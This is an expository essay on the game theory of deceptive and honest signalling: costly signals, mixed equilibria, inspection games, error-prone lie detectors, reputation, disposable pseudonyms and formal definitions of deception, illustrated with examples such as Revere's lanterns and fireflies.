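They explain it with a model in which some senders always pay what they promise and the rest always keep the money. A sender with no rival has no reason to promise more than the usual $5, so a higher offer looks suspicious. When senders compete, an honest one may offer $6 to beat a rival, and dishonest senders then offer $6 too. If only honest senders still offer $5, a receiver is indifferent between the two offers when five-sixths of the $6 offers are honest, since 5/6 × 6 = 5.

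The evidence is weaker than the slogan "6 is the new 5" suggests. Only four participants offered $6 in the first laboratory round with one sender, and only eight did so online. Online participants also took offers more literally. Under competition, 44 percent of those who saw an offer of $6 expected exactly $6. The two sets of beliefs behind the slogan differed significantly online but not in the laboratory. Many senders also handed over something between nothing and the full amount, which the model does not allow.

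Offers of $7 never gained the same acceptance. They made up 21 percent of all laboratory offers under competition, but the senders who made them handed over little, and receivers expected far less than $7.

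## How costs and checks limit lying

In Casella and colleagues' experiment, senders who promised $6 paid nothing to do so, whether or not they meant it. Receivers have more reason to believe a signal if sending it would leave a liar worse off. A used-car dealer can call any car reliable, but he would lose money if he gave a three-year guarantee on a bad one. Receivers can also check what senders tell them and penalise those they catch lying.

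### Signals that liars can't afford

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975 to explain extravagant signals such as the peacock's tail. Every peacock gains if peahens think he is healthy, but a huge tail burdens a weak male more than a strong one. If growing one harms a weak male more than the extra matings benefit him, only strong males will do it, and peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of health.

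The economist Michael Spence had already made a similar argument about education. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) analyses a version in which employers pay workers what they expect them to produce, which is 1 for a worker of low ability and 2 for one of high ability. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs less able workers twice as much. Appearing able raises a worker's pay by at most 1, so if a degree costs able workers 0.6 and less able workers 1.2, only the able can gain by getting one, and employers can use it to tell the two groups apart.

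The same reasoning applies to trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, compare people who expect a long relationship with people who will cheat at the first opportunity. Suppose someone gets 1 if nobody trusts him, 3 each time he honours trust, and 5 if he abuses it, which ends the relationship. Being trusted gives a cheat 4 more than not being trusted. An honest partner whose relationship has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round expects 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 in total, a gain of 14. A signal that costs between 4 and 14 therefore distinguishes the two, because only the honest partner gains by sending it.

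In Przepiorka and Diekmann's laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, however, the chance to send such a signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They think this happened because many participants honoured trust even when they stood to gain by cheating. In their model, too, an expensive signal is wasteful if receivers would have trusted most people without it.

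### When the signal is too cheap to stop liars

Suppose that 30 percent of senders are good types, such as competent builders, and the rest are bad types. Every sender gains 1 if the receiver accepts her. The receiver gets 1 for accepting a good type or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. Sending a signal costs good types 0.1 and bad types 0.4. If receivers always believed the signal, a bad type would still gain 0.6 by sending it, so the signal can't be completely honest.

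Signalling can still be partly honest. In one equilibrium, all good types and 3/7 of bad types send the signal, and receivers accept 40 percent of those who send it and nobody else. Of 1,000 senders, 300 are good and 700 are bad. All 300 good senders and 300 of the bad ones signal, so a signal is equally likely to come from either type.

Each side's behaviour gives the other a reason to continue:

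- A receiver who sees the signal is right half the time whether she accepts or rejects the sender, so she has no reason to change how often she accepts.
- A bad type who signals gains 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 0 on average, the same as if she stayed silent.
- A good type who signals gains 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3, so she always signals.
- A silent sender is certainly bad, so the receiver rejects her.

If receivers accepted half of all signals, every bad type would gain by signalling. Only 30 percent of signals would then come from good types, so receivers would do better to reject every signal. If receivers accepted only 30 percent of signals, bad types would stop signalling, so receivers could safely accept every signal.

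The signal raises the probability that a sender is good from 30 to 50 percent, but only good senders benefit from it. The receiver is right about half of the 600 senders who signal and all 400 who don't, so she earns 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 on average. She would earn the same by rejecting everyone, since 70 percent of senders are bad.

Raising the cost for bad types does not reduce lying until that cost exceeds the full value of being believed. In the table, the good types' cost stays at 0.1.

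| Cost to bad types | Bad types who signal | Signals that receivers accept | Average gain of a good type | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3/7 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 3/7 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 3/7 | 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | None | 100% | 0.9 | 1 |

When the signal's cost rises from 0.4 to 0.8, receivers become more willing to believe it, which restores the temptation to lie. The amount of lying depends on how much receivers lose from mistakes, not on the signal's cost. If a receiver lost three times as much by accepting a bad type as she gained by accepting a good one, only 1/7 of bad types would signal. This kind of equilibrium also requires receivers to reject senders they know nothing about. If most senders were good, and accepting a bad one was as harmful as rejecting a good one, receivers would accept everyone and nobody would need to signal.

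Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed this mixture of lying and doubt in 2013 as an alternative to the handicap principle. According to *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015), it appears in many signalling games with a partial conflict of interest. Suppose, for example, that 30 percent of workers in Wagner's education game are able and that a degree costs less able workers only 0.4. In the mixed equilibrium, 30 percent of the less able workers get a degree, and employers treat a degree as proof of ability 40 percent of the time.

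Kane and Zollman used computer simulations to test whether evolution would lead to such a mixture. They studied the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a chick, needy or healthy, can beg at some cost, and a parent decides whether to feed it. The parent wants to feed only a needy chick, but a healthy chick wants the food too. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which begging was costly enough for complete honesty, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of these games, very few starting populations became honest. In another 1,000 games, where begging cost too little for complete honesty, populations were much more likely to reach the mixed equilibrium.

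These were different games, so Kane and Zollman also gave chicks a choice between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. They concluded that partly honest communication with the low-cost signal was far more likely to evolve than either complete honesty or no communication. This partial honesty was less likely to evolve when the low-cost signal cost almost nothing, because parents in the mixed equilibrium then hardly ever respond to begging. The simulations drew payoffs at random, so they don't establish how common such mixtures are in nature. A population may also cycle around the mixture without settling, as lying and doubt rise and fall in turn.

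Hannah Rubin, Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and Simon Huttegger tested the theory in the laboratory. Their paper *Communication without common interest* (2020) reports that people can communicate partially even when the signal costs too little to align their interests. An earlier version, *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (2015), presents this as a challenge to the philosopher Paul Grice's assumption that speakers and listeners cooperate to make themselves understood.

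The experiment confirms that agents can still communicate when their interests conflict, but it is less clear why. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* notes that Rubin and her colleagues compared this treatment only with one in which interests were aligned, and didn't systematically test whether signalling costs produced the partial honesty. Participants in other experiments have also been more truthful than their payoffs alone would explain. A more demanding test would raise the liars' cost from 0.4 to 0.8 and measure whether receivers believed more signals while the amount of lying stayed the same.

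### Whether honest senders have to pay

An honest signal need not be costly to those who send it, contrary to Zahavi's principle. In the example of good and bad types, the signal is honest whenever sending it would cost bad types more than 1 and good types less than 1. The cost to good types could be 0.9, 0.1 or nothing. Bad types incur no cost because they never send the signal, so complete honesty may cost nobody anything if sending it is also costless for good types.

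In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) imagined an animal that can advertise any quality up to its real one for free, but dies if it advertises more. Every such animal advertises its true quality, at no cost. They proved that less drastic penalties can also make honest signals almost free, as long as the penalty rises sharply for signals even slightly above the truth.

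Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general method for finding honest equilibria in games where quality varies continuously. They showed that the cost to honest senders has no effect on whether the equilibrium is stable. The cost can even be negative. For example, someone who speaks good French may enjoy proving it in conversation, while a poor speaker would embarrass himself by trying. Stability depends on how a sender's payoff would change if she sent a different signal, so Számadó and colleagues prefer to speak of trade-offs and want biologists to abandon the handicap principle.

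Honest signals in nature can still be costly. Suppose a begging call attracts predators, making it equally dangerous for a hungry chick and a well-fed one. If food is worth 0.65 to the hungry chick and 0.25 to the well-fed one, the call must cost more than 0.25 to deter the well-fed chick, and the hungry chick bears the same cost. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest signals will be costly in such cases. Biernaskie and colleagues (2018) argue that the same general theory explains both costly signals and effectively cost-free ones, and that the crucial difference is how the traits started out before animals used them as signals.

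The critics are right that the cost to honest senders does not keep the signal honest. But honest senders can avoid that cost if something penalises liars alone, and not otherwise. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this by comparing peacocks with sparrows. In their sparrow example, which they concede biologists dispute, a male's black bib indicates how well he fights. A large bib is easy to grow, but other birds can test its owner by approaching or starting a fight, and they attack those that turn out to be weak. A peahen can't test a peacock this way, because his genetic quality will show only later, in their offspring.

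Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use cheap signals where their interests coincide or where receivers can verify the message, and costly ones otherwise. They extend the argument to human language. If people punish liars, the punishment depends on what the words mean, not on how hard they are to say, so any sound can carry any meaning.

Penalties that receivers impose may also deter lying for longer than the difficulty of producing a signal does. Evolution favours peacocks that need fewer resources to grow an impressive tail, which would gradually make the tail less reliable. A sparrow can't lower the penalty for a false bib, because other sparrows impose it. But those sparrows may misread an honest bib and attack its owner. A penalty that rises sharply for small exaggerations therefore works well only if the signal is easy to read accurately.

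### Why larger fines can leave lying unchanged

A sparrow may have to start a fight to test whether another's bib is honest, so a bird that never finds a cheat would do better not to test. The same is true of an insurer investigating claims or an AI agent auditing another agent's reports. Suppose that the receiver loses 1 by checking a claim, and that a check always exposes a false claim in time to prevent any harm. If she doesn't check a false claim, she loses 10. The sender gains 2 from a false claim that goes unchecked and loses 8 from one that is checked.

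If 20 percent of claims were false, leaving a claim unchecked would cost the receiver 2 on average. She would then check every claim, and lying would stop. But if nobody lied, she would be wasting her effort and would stop checking, and then lying would pay again. The two sides are in balance only when neither gains by changing:

receiver: share of false claims × 10 = 1, so 10 percent of claims are false

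sender: share unchecked × 2 = share checked × 8, so receivers check 20 percent of claims

Game theorists call this an inspection game. In the table, each row after the first changes one thing about the original example.

| Change | False claims | Claims that receivers check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| A sender caught lying loses 18 instead of 8 | 10% | 10% |
| A check costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 5% | 20% |
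| An undetected false claim costs the receiver 20 instead of 10 | 5% | 20% |
| A check exposes only half of false claims | 20% | 40% |

A larger fine reduces checking but not lying. The receiver decides whether to check based on how likely a claim is to be false, and the fine doesn't change what a check costs or saves her. If lying fell below 10 percent, she would stop checking, and lying would rise again. Raising the fine has a similar effect to raising the bad types' cost from 0.4 to 0.8, which made receivers more trusting without making senders more honest. Lowering the cost of a check does reduce lying, because checking is then worthwhile even when fewer claims are false.

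These results depend on several conditions, most importantly that the receiver decides whether to check each claim as it arrives and can't commit herself in advance. If senders knew that she would always check slightly more than 20 percent of claims, none of them would lie. She would spend about 0.2 per claim on checks, whereas in the equilibrium each claim costs her 1 in checks or losses. A larger fine would then be useful, because if a caught liar lost 18, checking slightly more than 10 percent of claims would deter all lying.

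The receiver must also gain nothing from the fine. If the receiver got the sender's loss of 8 as compensation, catching a liar would be worth 18 to her instead of 10, and false claims would fall to 1/18, or about 6 percent. A larger fine would then reduce lying further. This is a reason to reward checkers for the lies they find, although the reward also gives them a reason to accuse honest senders if nobody reviews their accusations.

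Enough senders must also be willing to lie. If only 4 percent of claims would be false without any checks, the receiver never checks, so a larger fine makes no difference. Lowering the cost of a check makes a difference only if it falls below 0.4. True claims must also be valuable enough for the receiver to keep listening. If 10 percent of claims are false, a true one must be worth at least about 1.1 to her, or she would do better to ignore all claims.

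The balance may also take time to return, so a larger fine could seem successful at first. If the fine rises while receivers are still checking 20 percent of claims, senders lose 2 per lie on average and have good reason to stop. Lying returns only as receivers notice that their checks find little and check less often.

### Lie detectors that make mistakes

Real checks miss some lies and wrongly flag some true statements. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to a signalling game in which the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong. The detector may be a technology, such as a filter for fraudulent email, or the sender's own tendency to give herself away. If it raised alarms at random, messages would be cheap talk, and if it were perfect, nobody could lie successfully. Kartik connects the same two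 extremes with a cost of lying, under which senders inflate their claims but nothing exposes them.

In the lantern example, suppose that every sexton is in British pay and that land and sea are equally likely. Without a detector, Revere would be right only half the time. Now suppose he has a friend who watches the sexton's face and warns him when a signal looks false. A suspicious friend flags 90 percent of false signals but also 30 percent of true ones. A lenient friend flags only 70 percent of false signals and 10 percent of true ones. The formulas in Pawlick and colleagues' paper give these results:

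| Friend | False signals flagged | True signals flagged | Signals that are true in equilibrium | How often Revere is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| Lenient | 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

With the suspicious friend, 750 of every 1,000 signals are true, and the friend flags 225 of them. He also flags 225 of the 250 false ones. A flagged signal is equally likely to be true or false, so Revere is willing to believe some and disbelieve others. Revere believes every unflagged signal and about a sixth of the flagged ones. With the lenient friend, the unflagged signals are the uncertain ones, since 225 are true and 225 are false. Revere reverses every flagged signal and about a sixth of the unflagged ones.

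Pawlick and colleagues prove that, at equal stakes, detectors that lean towards raising alarms lead senders to tell the truth at least half the time, while detectors that lean the other way have the opposite effect. They recommend the first kind where truthful communication is a goal in itself. But Revere is right just as often when the sender is three times as truthful. He does best with the balanced friend, whose two error rates are equal. Pawlick and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical experiments but left a general proof for later work.

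Even a fairly good detector is useless if one state is likely enough. If the troops came by land on more than 75 percent of nights, Revere would do better to prepare for land every time than to rely on either the suspicious or the lenient friend.

A deceiver can sometimes gain from an accurate detector. Pawlick and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its computer network with honeypots, decoy systems that waste intruders' time and record their methods. The company, as the sender, can make a decoy look busy or a real system look idle. An attacker wants to attack real systems and avoid decoys, and may notice signs that the company is faking the activity.

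If 10 percent of a company's systems are decoys and an attacker's detector is poor, he ignores it and attacks everything. With a better detector, he acts on the evidence and holds back from some systems, including some real ones. The company loses much more when he attacks a real system than when he recognises a decoy and withdraws, so it does better overall when he detects deception more accurately. But when 40 percent of the systems are decoys, the company does best against the least accurate detector.

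## How reputation limits lying

The friend who watches the sexton's face can warn Revere before he acts, but often the truth comes out only afterwards. By morning Revere knows which way the troops came, and he remembers what the lanterns signalled. He can't undo a mistake, but he can refuse to believe the sexton next time. A sexton who wants Revere to keep believing him may therefore tell the truth tonight even if a lie would benefit him.

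### When future trust outweighs a lie

Suppose a sender deals with the same receivers round after round. Being believed, rather than ignored, is worth *v* to her in each round, and a lie adds *g* to her payoff that round. After receivers act on a lie, they discover it with probability *q*, and if they do, they never believe her again. She gives each round a weight of δ relative to the round before. δ is most simply read as the chance that the relationship continues for another round.

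The trust she puts at risk is worth δ*v* in the next round, δ²*v* in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). A lie forfeits all of this with probability *q*, so honesty pays as long as

*g* ≤ *q*δ*v*/(1 − δ)

The condition is the same whether she is considering a single lie or plans to lie in every round until someone catches her. The table also gives δ/(1 − δ), the number of further rounds she can expect. The values in the table are for *g* = 3 and *v* = 1, so a lie gains her as much as three rounds of trust.

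| Lies that receivers discover | Smallest δ at which honesty pays | Further rounds she must expect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 3 |
| Half | 0.86 | 6 |
| One in ten | 0.97 | 30 |

A sender who can choose between lies will prefer those that are hard to discover. When δ is 0.9, an outright lie that is sure to be discovered loses her 9, so she won't tell it for a gain of 3. But a misleading hint that receivers see through only one time in ten has an expected loss of 0.9, so she will give it for a gain of 1.

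The condition holds only if receivers recognise the sender when she returns and learn the truth by acting and seeing what happens. If investigating took extra effort or money, they would investigate less as lies became rarer, as in the inspection game. Receivers also never discover some lies. If Revere guards the shore and no boats arrive, he may not find out whether the sexton lied or the British changed their minds.

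Receivers must also carry out their threat to ignore the sender, although doing so hurts them too. Ignoring her can sustain itself, as babbling does, but both sides would gain if receivers trusted her again, and a sender who expects this has less to fear from lying. If δ is 0.9, *g* is 3 and receivers discover every lie, ignoring her for three rounds would lower her payoff by 2.4, which is too little to deter her, but four rounds would lower it by 3.1, which is enough. If receivers discovered only half of all lies, they would have to ignore her for 11 rounds.

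Some forgiveness may be necessary, because honest senders make mistakes. Suppose one honest report in 20 turns out to be false and receivers can't tell it from a lie. If they never forgave, an honest sender would lose their trust after 20 rounds on average. The threat of losing trust would also deter less, because the sender might soon lose it anyway. With δ at 0.9, the largest gain from lying that the threat could outweigh would fall from 9 to about 5.9.

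### How a deceiver uses a good record

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured several radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans kept using them to send Moscow accurate and sometimes important information. Ettinger and Jehiel, who retell the story, infer that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust so that they could mislead it at a key moment. The plan didn't quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning to Moscow.

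In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know the sender's motives and can judge them only by her behaviour. The sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

A two-night version of the lantern game, with invented numbers, shows when an enemy does better by waiting to lie. Land and sea are equally likely, and Revere again divides his men between the shore and the road. His loss is the square of the share of men who end up in the wrong place. Four-fifths of the sextons are friends who always tell the truth. The rest are enemies who gain whatever Revere loses. The second night counts *w* times as much as the first.

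Suppose enemies tell the truth on the first night, so that Revere believes every signal. An enemy who lied that night would send all Revere's men to the wrong place and gain 1. In the morning Revere would know him for an enemy, and on the second night he would ignore the lanterns and split his men evenly, which gives the enemy 0.25*w*. An enemy who waits gains nothing on the first night. On the second, Revere still thinks he is probably a friend and sends 80 percent of his men where the lanterns point, so a lie gains 0.64*w*. Waiting is better if

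0.64*w* ≥ 1 + 0.25*w*

which means that the second night must matter at least 2.6 times as much as the first.

Revere can know all this and still be right to listen. If *w* is 5, he expects to lose 0.8 over the two nights by listening and 1.5 by ignoring the lanterns. Because the enemies want a good record, their first signals are as useful as a friend's. Sobel later pointed out that nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores messages, so Revere could avoid betrayal by never listening, but he would lose more than he saved.

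### What happened when the fifth period counted most

Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment with human and machine senders tested how well people judge such a record. The participants were mostly students in Paris. In each of the 20 periods, the state was 0 or 1 with equal probability. After hearing the sender's report, the receiver chose a number from 0 to 1 and lost the square of its distance from the true state. A human sender gained what the receiver lost. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

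A fifth of the senders were truthful machines. Receivers knew this and knew that human senders lied about half the time, but the researchers didn't tell them what human senders stood to gain. The researchers wanted to study when people lie rather than whether they are willing to, so they made each human sender lie 9, 10 or 11 times in the 20 periods and let her choose when.

The standard prediction is the sequential equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy and revises its beliefs after every message. A single lie reveals that the sender is human, and the receiver's best answer from then on is 1/2. A human who has told the truth four times can profit from lying in the fifth period only if few others do the same. If such senders outnumbered the machines, receivers should expect the fifth message to be false, and senders would do better to tell the truth. In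 equilibrium, therefore, about 15 percent of human senders tell the truth four times and then lie, and they earn no more than senders who lie earlier.

Among human senders, 27.5 percent told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. They averaged 362 points over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who had lied sooner. Of every 100 senders, 22 were humans who used this tactic and 20 were machines, so a receiver who had heard four true messages was more likely to be facing a deceiver than a machine.

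Receivers reacted sensibly after seeing at least one lie: their answers were on average 0.485 away from the message, which is close to ignoring it. But when a sender had not been caught lying, the average distance fell from 0.32 in the first period to slightly more than 0.28 in the fifth, when it should have risen sharply. Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 59 percent trusted the sender at least as much in the fifth period as before, and 24 percent became more cautious. The trusting receivers averaged 627 points over the five periods, less than the 675 they would have earned by ignoring every message, while the cautious ones averaged 701.

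Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that about three-quarters of people reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that humans lie half the time and assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every period, so he expects only one human in 16 to tell the truth four times in a row. Of 100 senders, he would expect 20 machines and 5 humans to have told the truth in all of the first four periods. He thinks each of those 5 humans is as likely as not to lie next, so he puts the chance that a sender with this record will lie at 10 percent. Coarse senders don't see that their messages affect later trust, so they lie at random. The remaining quarter of senders exploit the coarse receivers.

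The figure of a quarter was chosen to match how often senders used the tactic, so that match doesn't test the theory. The receivers' behaviour supports the theory better, because about a quarter of them became cautious. In additional sessions, receivers also estimated the probability that they faced a machine. The trusting receivers grew steadily more confident that they did, and treated the fifth period like any other.

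Several variants put more pressure on both theories.

| Version of the experiment | Human senders predicted to build trust and then lie in the fifth period | Human senders who did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15% | 27.5% |
| Senders free to lie as often as they liked | 15% | 28% |
| Only 10 percent of senders are machines | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers told what human senders gain | 15% | 21% |
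| Game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% |

Making the lies voluntary changed little, so the forced lying probably doesn't explain the main result. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, the share came close to the standard prediction, but it had fallen from the baseline when the standard theory predicted a rise. Senders passed up a large gain there, since the tactic earned 675 points and other tactics earned 403. The last row fits neither theory, and Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they can't explain well why so few senders built trust when the game ended with the period that mattered most.

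Experience helped receivers somewhat. In the baseline, 36 percent of those whom an earlier sender had deceived in this way became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 18 percent of the others. Receivers who knew what senders gained learned faster. In their first two games, the tactic earned senders 386 points and other tactics earned 278, but in the last three games it earned 285 and other tactics earned 298. A deceiver who relies on a good record therefore does best where new receivers keep arriving.

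### Honest senders who lie to look honest

Concern for reputation can also make a sender lie even when he wants what the receiver wants. The economist Stephen Morris studied an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences but doesn't want to seem biased. Suppose Revere suspects that bribed sextons tend to signal "land". A sincere sexton who thinks the troops are probably coming by land may signal "sea" so as not to look bribed. If the troops do come by land, Revere may put the wrong signal down to an honest mistake.

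The sexton may do this only because he wants Revere to trust him, so that his good advice has an effect on later nights. Morris found that if the adviser cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information. The formula for honest repetition omits this problem because it assumes that receivers punish lies, whereas here they punish messages that a biased sender would like to send.

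### Names that a liar can discard

All these results require a sender to keep the same name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked what happens when senders can freely change names, as they often can on the internet. They describe a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found her out and chased her away, she joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse.

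In their model, people meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, someone who cheats can return in the next round as an apparent newcomer.

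One way to deter players from cheating and then starting over as newcomers is for everyone to stop cooperating after any defection, but a single malicious player or accidental defection would then end all cooperation. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58 percent of the time. Starting over then lowers a cheat's expected payoff by 1, the amount she gained by cheating. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better.

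Newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they establish a reputation. A seller on eBay may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When two people trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation has to send his card first.

For a sender of messages, a newcomer's dues are a period of being disbelieved. The calculation is the same as for forgiveness, because a liar who takes a new name faces only the disbelief that every newcomer faces. With *g* at 3, *v* at 1 and δ at 0.9, receivers must ignore every newcomer for four rounds, even if every lie is detected. Honest newcomers lose as much as returning liars. These dues are also more wasteful than those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody gains when a receiver ignores a true signal, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the established player gains part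 of what the newcomer loses.

A fee for each new name could replace the dues, and people could then believe honest newcomers at once. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep poor people out. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose that an intermediary give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each online community. Encryption would let the intermediary certify the pseudonym without learning whose it was. People could still return under an uncertified name, but others would distrust it. The scheme requires the intermediary to tell applicants apart, which is harder when they are AI agents that someone can copy.

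### The largest exchange and the last

Reputation partly answers the objection that a reason to lie destroys a convention. The selective liar could gain 2 by lying on one occasion in ten. If every lie were discovered, and losing receivers' trust lowered her payoff by 1 in every later round, she would do best to tell the truth even on that occasion, as long as the chance of another round was at least two-thirds.

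Her reason for honesty also has the form that Lewis required, because the threat of losing trust matters to her only if she expects to be trusted. A fine could keep her honest whether or not she expected to be believed. In a single exchange, more trust gave a tempted speaker more reason to lie. In a lasting relationship, if receivers believe her with probability *b* both now and later, *b* multiplies both the gain from a lie and the value of future trust, so greater trust does not change which is larger.

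However, this reason depends on the future. With *v* at 1 and δ at 0.9, even permanent distrust can't deter a lie that gains more than 9. In the last exchange, the sender has no later trust to lose, so any gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. If both sides know which exchange is the last, receivers will ignore the signal in it. The sender then has no later trust to lose in the exchange before, so receivers will ignore that signal too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

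Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that people commonly seek a reputation early in a series of dealings, although some formal analyses of games with a fixed end don't allow for this. They found that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs is enough to make reputation matter in such games. Similarly, in the two-night lantern game, an enemy tells the truth on the first night only because Revere thinks he may be a friend, but this uncertainty doesn't stop the enemy from lying on the last night.

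Uncertainty about when the relationship will end can also help. In Friedman and Resnick's model, nobody knows in advance when they will leave, because people who knew would have a reason to cheat just before. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Steven Tadelis in which people can privately sell their names when they leave, so they have a reason to keep a good name to the end. A sexton can't sell his name to his successor. If Revere knows that the sexton is retiring tomorrow, the sexton's years of true signals are still evidence of his character, but protecting his reputation no longer gives him a reason to tell the truth.

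## Whether a lie that everyone expects still deceives

A receiver who has learned how often senders lie can allow for it. When the British have bribed a tenth of the sextons, Revere takes two lanterns to mean a 69 percent chance of a sea attack, and over many nights with two lanterns, the troops do come by sea that often. The bribed sextons have lied, but Revere's beliefs are as accurate as his evidence allows, so it is hard to say whether the sextons have deceived him. An executive in *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers, expressed the same doubt by asking, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?"

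### Predators that their prey expect

The blogger Zack M. Davis, who quotes the executive in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, explores the puzzle with two invented species of firefly. A *P. rey* firefly enters a new part of the forest. A potential mate is there with probability 1/3, a predator called *P. redator* with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash proves that a mate is there. Then a mutant predator copies the flash. The prey still responds as if the probability of a predator had fallen from 1/6 to 0, and the predator eats it. This flash meets Davis's provisional definition of deception as a signal that benefits the sender and lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state.

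Over many generations, the prey adapt. If every predator flashes, a flash comes from a mate with probability 2/3 and from a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey's estimate of the probability of a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so their beliefs become more accurate. By Davis's provisional definition, the flash is no longer deceptive, because the prey already account for the lie.

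| Predators that flash | Probability of a mate, given a flash | Probability of a predator, given a flash | Odds of a mate against a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | No predators |
| A quarter | 0.89 | 0.11 | 8 to 1 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 |

Before any flash, the odds of a mate against a predator were 2 to 1. If all predators imitate mates, a flash rules out an empty patch of forest but leaves those odds unchanged. If only some predators imitate mates, each false flash raises the apparent odds of a mate above 2 to 1.

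A commenter on Davis's post made the same point about people. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are bad and truthful, and 2 percent are bad liars. If you ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes, the probability that the stranger is good rises from 49 percent to 49/51, or about 96 percent. A liar who says yes has achieved what he wanted, even if you know all the percentages. Another commenter objected that bad people who think strategically would all lie, which would leave the probability at 49 percent. But this requires every bad person to be willing to lie, and some may have scruples about lying even if they have none about other things.

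The bribed sextons are also partial imitators. When one hangs two lanterns although the troops are coming by land, Revere's probability of a sea attack rises from 20 to 69 percent. He knows that about three in ten two-lantern signals are false, but he doesn't know which. Allowing for lies keeps him from becoming certain of a sea attack, but each lie still moves his belief away from the truth.

Whether a lie counts as moving someone away from the truth can depend on how an observer lists the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "good" and "bad", the liar's answer lowers the probability of the truth from 51 to 4 percent. If "bad liar" is listed separately, the same answer raises that probability from 2 to 4 percent.

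Another commenter described a seeker who doesn't know whether an object is north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and one-third want to hinder. When the object is in the north, a hostile witness says "south". The seeker then raises the probability of north from 1/4 to 1/3, but raises that of south from 1/4 to 2/3, and so walks directly away from the object. A definition of deception based only on the probability of the true state would not count this as deception.

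### Skyrms's definition and its repair

Skyrms gave the most influential formal definition of deception in his 2010 book *Signals*. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis test this definition on one of Skyrms's games, which they illustrate with the imaginary species mentioned earlier. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A female signals her type and the male chooses where to mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

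| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both prefer the beach, but a male who knew a female's type would take her elsewhere. Two codes get them to the beach:

- In the vague code, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, as if each said, "I am terrestrial or amphibious." The male thinks the two types equally likely and chooses the beach, where he is sure of 8, over dry land or water, where he would average 5.
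- In the muddled code, each of these two types sends its own signal seven-ninths of the time and the other type's signal otherwise. A male who receives the "terrestrial" signal is right to give 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious. Dry land would bring him 7.8 on average, so he still chooses the beach.

Aquatic females have their own signal in both codes, and the male takes them to the water.

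Suppose an amphibious female uses the vague signal. It raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, although she is not. Her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew her type, and his is 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him.

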